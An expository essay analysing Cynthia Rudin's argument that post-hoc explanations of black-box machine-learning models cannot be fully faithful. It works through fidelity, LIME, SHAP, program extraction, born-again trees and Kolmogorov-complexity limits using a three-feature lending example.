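# The argument that post-hoc explanations of black-box models cannot be fully faithful

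## Black boxes, post-hoc explanations and faithfulness

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to past cases and people use to predict new ones, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a scan shows a tumour. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how the model gets from an input to an answer. A common remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which someone produces after the model is built, using something other than the model itself to describe its behaviour. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that any such explanation must misrepresent the model somewhere, and that high-stakes decisions call for models people can understand directly.

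The argument depends on a few terms that researchers use loosely. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that different authors call the same property "robustness", "stability" or "fidelity".

A model may be called a "black box" because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin points out that if a complicated model is open to inspection, outsiders at least know which variables it uses and can take it apart to study the pieces. With a secret model, they may not even be able to submit test cases, however simple the formula is. Rudin thinks COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict rearrest, is a simple secret model. Publishing the formula ends the secrecy but doesn't make a complicated model easier to understand. Secrecy can also lead to complexity, since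 competitors can easily reverse-engineer a very simple secret model, which gives its owner a reason to complicate it.

### A lender with three questions

When a US lender refuses credit, the law requires it to send the applicant a notice giving the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rule, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing such notices when a machine-learning model makes the decision.

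A much smaller lender might use a neural network that takes three yes/no features: stable income (I), low debt (D) and long credit history (L). The network approves an application when at least two of the three are "yes". Applicants see only the decisions. A table of eight rows lists the network's decision for every possible input, so anyone with the table can check an explanation against what the network does. This is rarely possible outside a toy example.

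| Stable income (I) | Low debt (D) | Long history (L) | Network's decision | "Approve if income is stable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse | approve (differs) |
| no | yes | yes | approve | refuse (differs) |
| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse | refuse |
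| no | no | no | refuse | refuse |

The last column holds a candidate explanation that a loan broker might give clients: "This lender approves people with a stable income." It is an explanation model, a second, simpler model built to reproduce the black box's outputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines the term as any interpretable approximation of the original model.

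The broker's rule is a global explanation model, because it covers every applicant. Craven and Shavlik (1995) presented an early example in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm queries a neural network and grows a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, to approximate the network's outputs. A local explanation model only has to match the black box at and near one input, and it may be badly wrong elsewhere.

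### Fidelity

How well does the broker's rule do? Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe the standard measure, fidelity. One calculates it exactly like accuracy, but with the black box's answers in the place of the true outcomes. Write $f$ for the black box, $g$ for the explanation model and $X$ for the set of inputs on which to compare them. Then

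$$\text{fidelity}(g,f)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\,[\,g(x)=f(x)\,],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two models agree on $x$ and 0 if they do not. For outputs that are numbers, researchers replace the bracket with a measure of distance, such as the squared difference. Fidelity has nothing to do with being right about the world. An explanation model with perfect fidelity to a bad lending model makes all the same bad loans.

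The income rule agrees with the network on 6 of the 8 rows, so its fidelity is 75%. It fails for the applicant whose only "yes" is a stable income, and for the applicant who has low debt and a long credit history but no stable income. The network treats its three features alike, so "approve if debt is low" and "approve if the credit history is long" also match it on 6 of the 8 rows.

Any rule that leaves out one feature, however elaborate, can match the network on at most six of the eight applicants. For example, a rule that ignores credit history must give the same answer to two applicants who differ only in their credit history. But when exactly one of the other two features is "yes", the network approves the applicant with the long history and refuses the one with the short history, so the rule must get one of them wrong. The table has two such pairs (stable income with high debt, and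 unstable income with low debt), so the rule makes at least two mistakes. The same reasoning applies to a rule that ignores income or debt.

These figures count every row equally, but real applicants are not spread evenly across the rows, and fidelity depends on who applies. If nobody from the two failing rows applied, the income rule would score 100% even though neither model had changed. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, conclude that people may need to reassess an explanation method in each place they use it. Their example is an animal recognizer whose explanations ignore marsupials, which is reasonable in North America but not in Australia.

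### LIME and SHAP

The two best-known methods explain one prediction at a time. Both produce a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number representing its share in the prediction.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The method needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the black box on each copy, gives the copies closest to the original the most weight, and fits a simple model (usually a linear one) to the results. Formally, LIME looks for the explanation model

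$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g).$$

Here $G$ is a family of simple models, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error in approximating $f$ with $g$, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to points closer to $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity, such as a cap on the number of features.

Consider an applicant with a stable income, low debt and a short credit history, whom the network approves. Changing the answers in every possible combination produces the eight rows of the table. Suppose a row's weight is halved for each answer that differs from the applicant's. The weighted linear fit then gives stable income a coefficient of 5/9, low debt 5/9 and long history 4/9. If the user wants only two features, credit history is dropped, and the explanation amounts to "approve if income is stable and debt is low". This rule has local fidelity but not global fidelity. It matches the network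 for this applicant and for the three applicants who differ in a single answer, but it gets two of the other four rows wrong. Its score of 6 out of 8 over the whole table is the best that any rule without credit history can achieve.

The method can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject.

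SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the method of Lundberg and Lee, borrows a formula from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Begin with the prediction one would expect knowing nothing about the applicant. Reveal the features one after another and note how far each one moves the expected prediction. The order matters, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. If $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, and $F$ is the set of all features, feature $i$ receives

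$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

For the same applicant, with approval as 1, refusal as 0 and all eight rows equally likely, the starting expectation is 1/2. Learning first that income is stable raises it to 3/4, and learning next that debt is low raises it to 1, after which the short credit history changes nothing. But learning about the short history first lowers the expectation to 1/4. Averaged over all six orders, the changes are +1/3 for income, +1/3 for debt and −1/6 for history. They add up to 1/2, the difference between the starting expectation and the network's output. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they proved that only one attribution of this additive form satisfies it along with two other conditions they consider desirable. The number of subsets doubles with each new feature,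 which makes exact calculation slow when there are many features, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations.

Some post-hoc explanations do not imitate the model. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. For this applicant, the set is stable income and low debt. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, usually close to the original, for which the model would have decided differently. An example is the same applicant with high debt.

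### Outputs, computation and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the black-box model. Fidelity measures one part of this, which is how well the explanation's outputs agree with the model's. Agreement in computation is a stricter requirement because the explanation must name the features and steps the model actually uses.

An explanation can match a model's outputs without describing how the model computes them. Suppose that, in the lender's records, everybody with a stable income owned a home and nobody else did. The rule "approve if the applicant owns a home" would then have the same fidelity as the income rule, although the network has no input for home ownership. Even an explanation with perfect fidelity can describe the wrong computation. Two networks could give identical outputs for every combination of features, one by adding up the "yes" answers and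 comparing the total with two, the other by checking the three possible pairs of features in turn. A description of the pair-checking would match every output of the adding network but describe steps that network never takes.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identified the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. This assumption lets people treat fidelity as a test of faithfulness. The adding and pair-checking networks are a counterexample to it. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the model's reasoning process, whereas Shanklin and colleagues define it by the model's behaviour on a particular input, which is much easier to satisfy.

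Feature attributions are also hard to check, because a list of numbers does not by itself give a prediction to compare with the black box's. Researchers instead test attributions by erasure. They remove the features marked as important and see whether the output changes, or keep only those features and see whether it stays the same. For the applicant with three "yes" answers, switching any one of them to "no" leaves the approval in place, so by the removal test no single feature mattered, yet SHAP gives each of them +1/6. Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of three established measures of this general kind can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

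Plausibility, as distinct from faithfulness, is how convincing an explanation sounds to people. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations that then explains another model's decisions. Its explanations will sound human, but nothing ensures that they match what the model did. They also warn against asking people to judge faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Experiments in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) support this distinction. Some training methods made explanations more plausible but improved fidelity less consistently, and another made models more robust against misleading shortcuts in the data but could lower the fidelity of their explanations.

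### Inherently interpretable models

Rudin instead recommends a model "constrained in model form" so that people can follow its computation. The constraint varies by field, and Rudin denies that one definition could serve them all. For tables of meaningful features, the model often uses only a few of them, in a short list of if-then rules or a score that adds up points. The small lender could replace its network with a scorecard that gives one point for each "yes" and approves at two points. Applicants would then receive the calculation itself as the reason for the decision. Subhash and colleagues express this in their notation by setting the explanation equal to the model.

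A model can also be readable in parts. Dasgupta and colleagues note that nobody can take in a large decision tree, but a person can still follow the one path that led to a given decision if the tree is not too deep. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. They cite attention mechanisms, components of neural networks that weight parts of the input, which researchers had taken to be self-explanatory until later tests cast doubt on that.

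Whether an interpretable model can match a black box on a given problem depends partly on the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models of a given class whose accuracy on a dataset is close to the best achieved. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1 to 3% as the typical margin.

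## The argument that explanations must be wrong

The reasoning behind Rudin's claim takes up only a few sentences. Rudin published it in a 2018 workshop paper and kept it in the longer version of 2019. The passage opens with "Explanations must be wrong", on the grounds that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and people would then need only the explanation. In steps:

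1. An explanation is a separate model that people build to reproduce a black box, and that they can understand.
2. An explanation that agreed with the black box everywhere would equal it.
3. The black box would then be a model people can understand, and they could discard it and keep the explanation.
4. People cannot understand a true black box.
5. Therefore any explanation of a true black box disagrees with it somewhere.

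Rudin does not spell out "and that they can understand" in step 1, but the argument fails without that condition, because a perfect copy of a neural network agrees with the original everywhere and explains nothing. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) makes a similar point about image recognition. Programmers need fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognize objects. After training, they can inspect all of its millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They then have a complete description of the network but still understand very little about how it works.

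### Leaving something out and getting something wrong

Step 1 treats every explanation as a second model with an answer for every input, but many explanations are not models. Rudin's own example is the statement that people who are behind on existing credit are more likely to default on a new loan. This describes a trend, and may do so perfectly accurately, but it gives no answer for any particular applicant. Rudin suggests calling much of this work summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

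The small lender's network shows how an incomplete statement differs from a false one. Suppose someone knows that the network takes three yes/no features but has never seen its decisions. The table has eight rows with two possible decisions each, so there are $2^8=256$ ways the network might behave. Then the lender approves an applicant with a stable income, low debt and a short credit history, which leaves 128. The lender adds that a stable income and low debt guarantee approval whatever the credit history, which settles one more row and leaves 64. This statement leaves the other six rows open, but the network's real behaviour is still among the 64 possibilities. The broker's rule, taken as a complete account, is that the lender approves people with a stable income and nobody else. That leaves only one possibility, which does not match the network's real behaviour.

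According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), much of the research on post-hoc explanation assumes, usually without discussing it, that an explanation should add information about the model beyond the prediction itself. That information can be partial and still correct, because an omission leaves too many possibilities open but doesn't exclude the real one, as an error does. For example, a weaker version of the broker's rule, that the lender approves more of the people with a stable income than of those without, is true. The lender approves three of the four rows with a stable income and one of the four without.

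Rudin relies on this in an appendix, which describes a lending model with hundreds of conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal. One condition might be a recent missed payment together with a high share of delinquent accounts. The full model could fill several pages, but a refused client needs to see only one condition that applies, because it guarantees refusal whatever else is in the credit history. Rudin uses the example to show that people can still get short reasons from a large rule model itself. But if the same condition guaranteed a refusal by a neural network, the statement would be just as true of the network, though it would be difficult to prove.

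This defence works only if people know where a partial statement stops applying. LIME's linear model produces a number for every possible input, including inputs nothing like the applicant's. A user cannot tell from the coefficients how far from the applicant's input they remain accurate, and so can easily mistake a good local description for a general one. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) similarly argues that post-hoc methods can produce scientific insight, provided that researchers present the results as approximations and test them rigorously.

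### Two meanings of "equal"

Step 2 infers that two things are equal because they agree everywhere, but both "equal" and "agree everywhere" are ambiguous. "Everywhere" might mean every case that actually comes up, in which case fidelity depends on who applies. If income and credit history always gave the same answer among the lender's applicants, "approve if the credit history is long" would match every real decision while naming only one of the network's three features. The rule would fail if someone applied with a stable income, low debt and a short history. Agreement therefore implies equality only if "everywhere" includes every possible input, even those nobody has submitted.

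"Equal" is the more serious problem, because it might mean giving the same outputs or computing them in the same way. Rudin cares about both, and points out that an explanation model could use race to reproduce a recidivism score almost perfectly, even though the score itself does not use race. In medicine, the objection is usually about computation. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reports that critics fault these explanations for approximating a model's reasoning without replicating it. The paper accepts that description but argues that the explanations are still useful.

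Real networks can learn the same task and compute it differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes small networks trained to add numbers modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a clock with 59 hours. The networks learned to place each number at a point on a circle. Some add the two angles, much as a clock hand turns through one angle and then another. Others take the midpoint of the two points. All pairs of numbers with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so finding the right line (or the right pair of opposite pizza slices) gives the answer.

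The method affects the scores a network gives the possible answers before it picks the highest. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the three main circles in one of the midpoint networks, a formula for the midpoint method accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for a formula for adding angles. Someone who explained this network as adding angles on a clock face could predict its answers and still be wrong about how it reaches them.

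How different the two methods are depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Researchers have not settled on the right level. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, write that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and they propose a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without stating it. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets a demanding standard, under which the interpretation must be a readable program that matches the network component by component, and replacing a network component with its counterpart in the program must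 have a negligible effect on the output.

A program that met this standard would be faithful to the network's computation at a chosen level of detail, without being the network itself. If an explanation had to reproduce every multiplication, only a copy of the network would qualify. By that stricter standard, a doctor's account of how the heart pumps blood would also be unfaithful, since it leaves out the individual cells, and Rudin's conclusion would no longer be specific to black boxes.

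The ambiguity carries over into step 3. People understand a function through a description of it, such as a formula, a table or a program, and one description of a function can be much easier to read than another. If "equal" means having the same computation, then understanding the explanation does amount to understanding the black box, but the argument proves only that the explanation computes its answers differently, and those answers might all be right. If "equal" means having the same outputs, the conclusion is about wrong answers, as Rudin intends, but step 3 then needs the extra assumption that a model counts as understandable whenever a readable description of its function exists.

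### A short rule for a complicated network

The small lender's network might have thousands of weights and still approve exactly those applicants with at least two "yes" answers. That rule is a post-hoc explanation that is never wrong, and anyone with the table can state it in one line.

Researchers have extracted the same rule from a trained network. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that turns networks into short Python programs. The researchers used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which here were the digit to write down and the digit to carry. MIPS replaces the clusters with bits,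 which turns the network into a lookup table, and then searches for a short formula that reproduces the table. For the carry it found `b+c+d>1`, which means that at least two of the three bits are 1.

Another of Michaud and colleagues' networks learned to output the sum of the last five numbers in a list. They extracted one program from it with their simplification steps and one without. The simplified program stores the last five numbers and adds them up. The other starts five variables at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, adds and subtracts them in various combinations at each step, and outputs 483 minus the fourth variable. Both programs give the exact answer for every list, but only the simplified one would help anyone understand the network.

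MIPS produced fully accurate programs for 32 of 62 tasks, all of them small exercises with bits and integers, so its success is no evidence that large commercial networks have equivalent short programs.

For any random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, there is a single decision tree that gives the same output for every possible input. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) present an algorithm that finds the smallest such tree. They tested it on forests of ten small trees and counted the leaves, which are the end points where a tree gives its answer, averaging the counts over ten runs.

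| Data | Leaves in the whole forest | Fewest leaves in an exact single tree |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 46.7 | 37.1 |
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 39.2 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 53.7 | 169.7 |
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 890.1 |

For rearrest and credit, the exact explanation is somewhat smaller than the model. For breast cancer, it is more than fourteen times as large, and a tree with 890 leaves is hard to follow.

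An exact tree is large partly because it has to copy the forest everywhere, even for combinations of features that no record contains or that cannot occur, such as a pregnant man. Vidal and colleagues also built breast-cancer trees with the least possible depth, which averaged 2,279 leaves. Removing the branches that no training record reached reduced the average to 36. Accuracy on new patients fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, so the smaller trees must have disagreed with the forest about some of those patients.

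Rudin addresses short, exact explanations in a parenthesis: "this is a case where the original model would be interpretable". On this view, the lender's network only looked like a black box, and the lender should replace it with the two-out-of-three rule. As advice, this is hard to fault, because the rule makes the same decisions and applicants can check it themselves.

It is less satisfying as a defence of the argument, because it depends on what "black box" means. If a black box is a model that nobody can follow in its existing form, the binary adding network was one until Michaud and colleagues extracted the program. That program explained the network and got everything right on the tests, so Rudin's conclusion is false. If a black box is a model whose function has no exact description that people can follow, the conclusion is true, but only by definition, because a fully faithful explanation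 would be such a description. Rudin's own definition, "a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend", is closer to this second meaning.

This definition is hard to use because people can't tell from a model's weights whether it applies. They have to search for a short exact description, which is itself post-hoc explanation, and failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. For example, MIPS failed on networks that output the smallest number so far, or whichever of 0 and 1 has appeared more often, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote correct programs for both tasks from examples alone. How often complicated models have no short equivalent is partly a mathematical question.

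The argument does not apply to models that are black boxes only because they are secret. Suppose the lender switched to the points scorecard and refused to publish it. An outsider who could submit eight test applications, one for each row of the table, would have an exact account of it. No contradiction arises, because the scorecard was understandable all along.

### The husky and the flute

Rudin separately argues that an explanation may be correct and yet leave out so much that it makes no sense. The main example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Researchers can produce such a map for any label the network could assign, including ones it did not choose. The 2019 paper shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two maps, one highlighting the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute",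 and they look almost the same.

Both maps may be accurate, since the dog's face may really have the most influence on both scores. But a statement that holds equally well for the husky and the flute cannot explain why the network scored the husky higher. Similarly, the lender could tell every applicant that the decision depended on income, debt and credit history. Because that is true of every approval and refusal, a refused applicant would learn nothing from it. Rudin also objects that researchers tended to publish maps only for images the network had labelled correctly, which can give readers false confidence in both the map and the network.

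How much an omission matters depends on what the person asking wants to know. Rudin grants that saliency maps can show which parts of an image are irrelevant. LIME's list of words for the newsgroup classifier left out how the classifier combined them, but it was enough to reveal a reliance on message headers. The guarantee that a stable income and low debt lead to approval leaves out most of the lender's table, but it fully answers an applicant who asks why the lender said yes. The two husky maps are a good objection to using saliency maps to explain why a model chose one label over another, but they do not show that every incomplete explanation is bad.

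### The claim that survives

A narrower version of Rudin's conclusion does hold:

If no description that people can understand matches a model's output for every possible input, then any understandable explanation model that gives an output for every input must differ from the original model on at least one.

The argument covers global explanation models, such as the broker's rule or a decision tree that imitates a neural network, whenever both the function the black box computes and the way it is written are complicated. It covers a local explanation model like LIME's only if people apply that model to all inputs. Such a model may be exact near the input it was meant for.

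The claim that explanations must be wrong does not apply to trends, guarantees or counterfactuals, because these do not give an answer for every input. A feature attribution concerns a single prediction, so it cannot be wrong about the model's other outputs, though it may well misdescribe the computation. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes a field divided between researchers who follow Rudin in thinking that nobody can ever explain a black box faithfully and others who think it is possible but very hard, because they have no control over how the model was built. Rudin's argument supports the first view only for explanation models that cover every input.

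The argument also doesn't establish how often an explanation is wrong. "At least one" error could mean errors for a tenth of all applicants, or for a single combination of features that no applicant will ever have, so it takes a further argument to show that the explanation should be distrusted.

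## What can be proved about simple explanations of complex models

The part of Rudin's argument that still holds applies only to models with no exact description that people can understand. Mathematicians have no measure of how understandable a description is, but they can measure its length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function $f$, written $K(f)$, is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that gives $f$'s output for every input. The choice of programming language matters little because a program can begin with a translator from one language to another, which adds a fixed number of bits.

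Kolmogorov complexity depends on the function a model computes, not on how elaborate the model is. However many weights the small lender's network has, a program can reproduce its output by storing the eight decisions in the table, at one bit each, and using a fixed routine to look up a row.

Most functions are far less compact. With 20 yes/no features, the table has $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ rows, and each way of filling it in is a different function. Only $2^{k+1}-1$ programs have $k$ bits or fewer, and each computes at most one function. So fewer than one function in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than its table. A trained network can easily be an exception. If it has 500 weights of 16 bits each, the weights and a fixed routine for running the network make a program of a little over 8,000 bits.

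### The least possible error

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, counts an explanation as interpretable if its complexity is at most $k$ bits. The least error that any such explanation can achieve is

$$\varepsilon_f(k)=\min_{g:\,K(g)\le k}\mathcal{E}(f,g).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far the explanation $g$ is from the model $f$. It can be the worst-case error, which is the largest difference on any input, or the average error, which weights each input by how often it occurs.

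The worst-case error is above zero whenever $k$ is smaller than $K(f)$. No program of $k$ bits or fewer computes $f$, because otherwise $K(f)$ would be at most $k$. Each of the $2^{k+1}-1$ candidates therefore differs from $f$ on some input, so its worst-case error is above zero. Because there are finitely many candidates, the smallest of these errors is also above zero.

Under Rao's complexity gap theorem, any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. This is nearly true by definition, because $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the model $f$ exactly, so any shorter program must differ from it somewhere. The counting step in the proof adds a little when outputs are numbers, because it rules out a series of short programs that get arbitrarily close to the model. It adds nothing for yes/no decisions, where the worst-case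 error is either 0 or 1.

In Rudin's argument, this theorem supports the step from "people cannot understand a black box" to "any explanation disagrees with it somewhere" by replacing "people can understand" with "at most $k$ bits". It does not support the premise that an explanation is a second model with an answer for every input, because Rao includes that in the definition of an explanation. The count of programs is better evidence for Rudin, since it shows that functions with no short exact description are extremely common. But no algorithm can calculate $K(f)$ for every function, so we can't rely on calculating it to check whether a particular model is one of them.

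### Applicants who never apply

Rao makes the same claim for average error, but that version is false if some inputs never occur. Suppose a lender's model uses 20 features, and no program much shorter than a million bits can reproduce its full table of outputs. Suppose also that every applicant gives the same 20 answers, and the model approves them. The program "approve everyone" is only a few bits long and has an average error of zero.

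Rao's proof mishandles the missing inputs. It replaces the model's outputs on those inputs with the outputs of some simple function, and correctly argues that a short explanation would then give a short program for the altered model. Rao then adds the information needed to restore the original outputs and concludes that the result would be a program for the original model shorter than $K(f)$, which is impossible. But that information may take nearly $K(f)$ bits. In the example, it consists of the decisions for all the other 1,048,575 rows. The claim holds if every input in a finite table has some chance of occurring, by the same counting argument as before.

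The mistake matters because fidelity measures average error. An explanation can match a model on every recorded case and still be much simpler than the model, like the pruned breast-cancer trees of Vidal and colleagues. But the two still disagree on other inputs. According to a theorem in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), a modest shift towards inputs that used to be rare can expose errors that had barely affected the average.

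Rao's calculation shows that for nearly every yes/no function, any explanation up to about 18% of the table's length is wrong on at least a quarter of the rows. With 20 features, that limit is roughly 189,000 bits, far more than anyone would want to read as an explanation, so for almost all functions a readable explanation model is wrong very often. Rao claims the same minimum error for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is too strong. A program could store three quarters of the table, give the more common of the two answers for all remaining rows, and be wrong on at most an eighth of the rows.

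This doesn't carry over to trained models, which are not random functions. Complexity alone does not determine how large the error is. In *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi studied the same trade-off between length and error for compressed data and proved that the curve can take almost any shape.

Two models with 20 yes-or-no features can each need a program of about 65,000 bits, yet a simple rule may approximate one far better than the other. For example, one model approves when at least two of the first three answers are "yes", except on a random 0.7% of inputs, where it does the opposite. Another ignores four features and looks up its decision in a random table indexed by the other 16. The two-out-of-three rule is wrong about the first model on only 0.7% of inputs, but any one-line rule is wrong about the second on nearly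 half.

### Short programs that nobody can follow

A program can take up few bits and still be hard to understand. The 500-weight network above takes up about as many bits as a thousand characters of text, but few people could predict its decisions by reading the weights.

Turing machines are extreme examples of how following a system's rules can be much easier than knowing what it will do. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of instructions. A machine with five internal states and two symbols has ten instructions, which anyone can carry out with pencil and paper. There are about 16.7 trillion such machines, so 44 bits are enough to specify any one of them. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) shows that the longest any of them can run on a blank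 tape before stopping is 47,176,870 steps. Some never stop. One of these, Skelet #1, goes through more than $5.41\times10^{51}$ steps of apparent chaos before it settles into an endless loop. For another, Skelet #17, the computer-checked proof that it never stops is almost 7,000 lines long.

An impossibility proof can still use length, because it only has to assume that an explanation must be short to be understood. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) defends this weaker assumption with an estimate of reading speed. A person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, while a language model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 billion bits even when heavily compressed.

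Suzuki and Wang also proved a theorem that relates the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the task. Suppose a computer can use the explanation and the input to calculate how likely the model is to give each possible output. If the model is good, it gives the right output a high probability, and a standard coding method can then specify that output in very few extra bits. The explanation and those bits together form a program that produces the right output from the input, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program, apart from some small terms. So if the right answers are complex and the model is good, a completely faithful explanation must be long.

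The theorem is relevant to models that write text or draw images, but not to yes/no decisions, because one bit is enough to state the right answer, however hard it is to find. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up on complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the purpose at hand.

### What a recipient can learn

None of the theorems above apply to partial explanations, because these don't give an answer for every input. But people might still learn very little from them. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, an explanation should narrow down the model's possible behaviour by more than the prediction already does.

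In the small lender example, approving the applicant with a stable income, low debt and a short credit history left 128 ways the network might behave. If the lender also discloses this applicant's SHAP values of +1/3, +1/3 and −1/6, only one of the 128 fits, the two-out-of-three rule. In this tiny example, one can therefore work out the network's entire behavior from the SHAP values of a single approved applicant.

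Counting fails when features are continuous, like income in dollars, because there are infinitely many possible models. Günther and colleagues start from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions, which represents what the recipient knows about the model in advance. $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ contains the functions in the class that give the observed prediction, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ contains those that fit the explanation as well. Now draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ other inputs and list every pattern of outputs that each set of functions could produce on them. The explanation is informative if, with some probability above zero, the second list is shorter:

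$$\Pr_{S}\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0.$$

An explanation can be perfectly accurate and fail this test. The simplest example is one that just repeats the prediction.

The results cover SHAP values and counterfactuals, as defined earlier, along with gradients and anchors. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each feature at the exact input. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above $40,000 and debt below $5,000", together with the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the applicant.

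| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | slopes have a known limit and can't change abruptly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor without exceptions | | the model is a decision tree, even a very deep one |
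| Any counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Nearest counterfactual | | the model is a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The proofs of the negative results are similar. Each starts with any model that gives the right prediction and changes it in a region so small that a random sample will almost certainly miss it. For a gradient, a tiny change to the model at the applicant's exact input can produce whatever slope the explanation reports without changing any other prediction in the sample. SHAP also depends on predictions farther from that input, but apart from the overall average, it uses only inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If incomes are continuous, a random sample almost never contains anyone with exactly the same income. A deep enough tree can isolate those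 inputs in very thin slices and make any predictions elsewhere.

Günther and colleagues show that the negative results still hold with any finite number of explanations, because the same argument applies near each explained input. For anchors, this requires that the rules don't overlap.

A limit on complexity removes this freedom. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so once it has matched that many different outputs, it has no leaves left to produce a required SHAP value. An anchor without exceptions or a nearest counterfactual is informative for a different reason: it shows the decision across a whole region. For example, if a lender approves an applicant, it also approves everyone closer to that applicant than the nearest person it would refuse. Ordinary counterfactual software doesn't guarantee that the example it finds is the nearest, so its results don't establish the decision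 for a whole region.

Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations at every input only if the model is already simple. This resembles Rudin's remark that a black box with a short exact explanation would have been interpretable all along. Their theorems support a slightly different claim, that usefulness depends on whether the recipient knows the model is simple. If a lender uses a shallow tree but applicants have no reason to rule out a deep one, they can't infer anything for certain about other cases from SHAP values. If "useful" only means "informative", then anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals are counterexamples to the conjecture, since both are informative even for very deep trees.

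Calling an explanation "uninformative" is also harsh, because it means only that the recipient can't rule out any behaviour with certainty. Someone who thinks that wild jumps near the applicant are unlikely can still learn something from a gradient. An explanation can also count as "informative" while telling the recipient very little. For a tree of depth 20, the proof establishes a difference only on samples of about a million inputs, and it doesn't show how anyone could use the difference.

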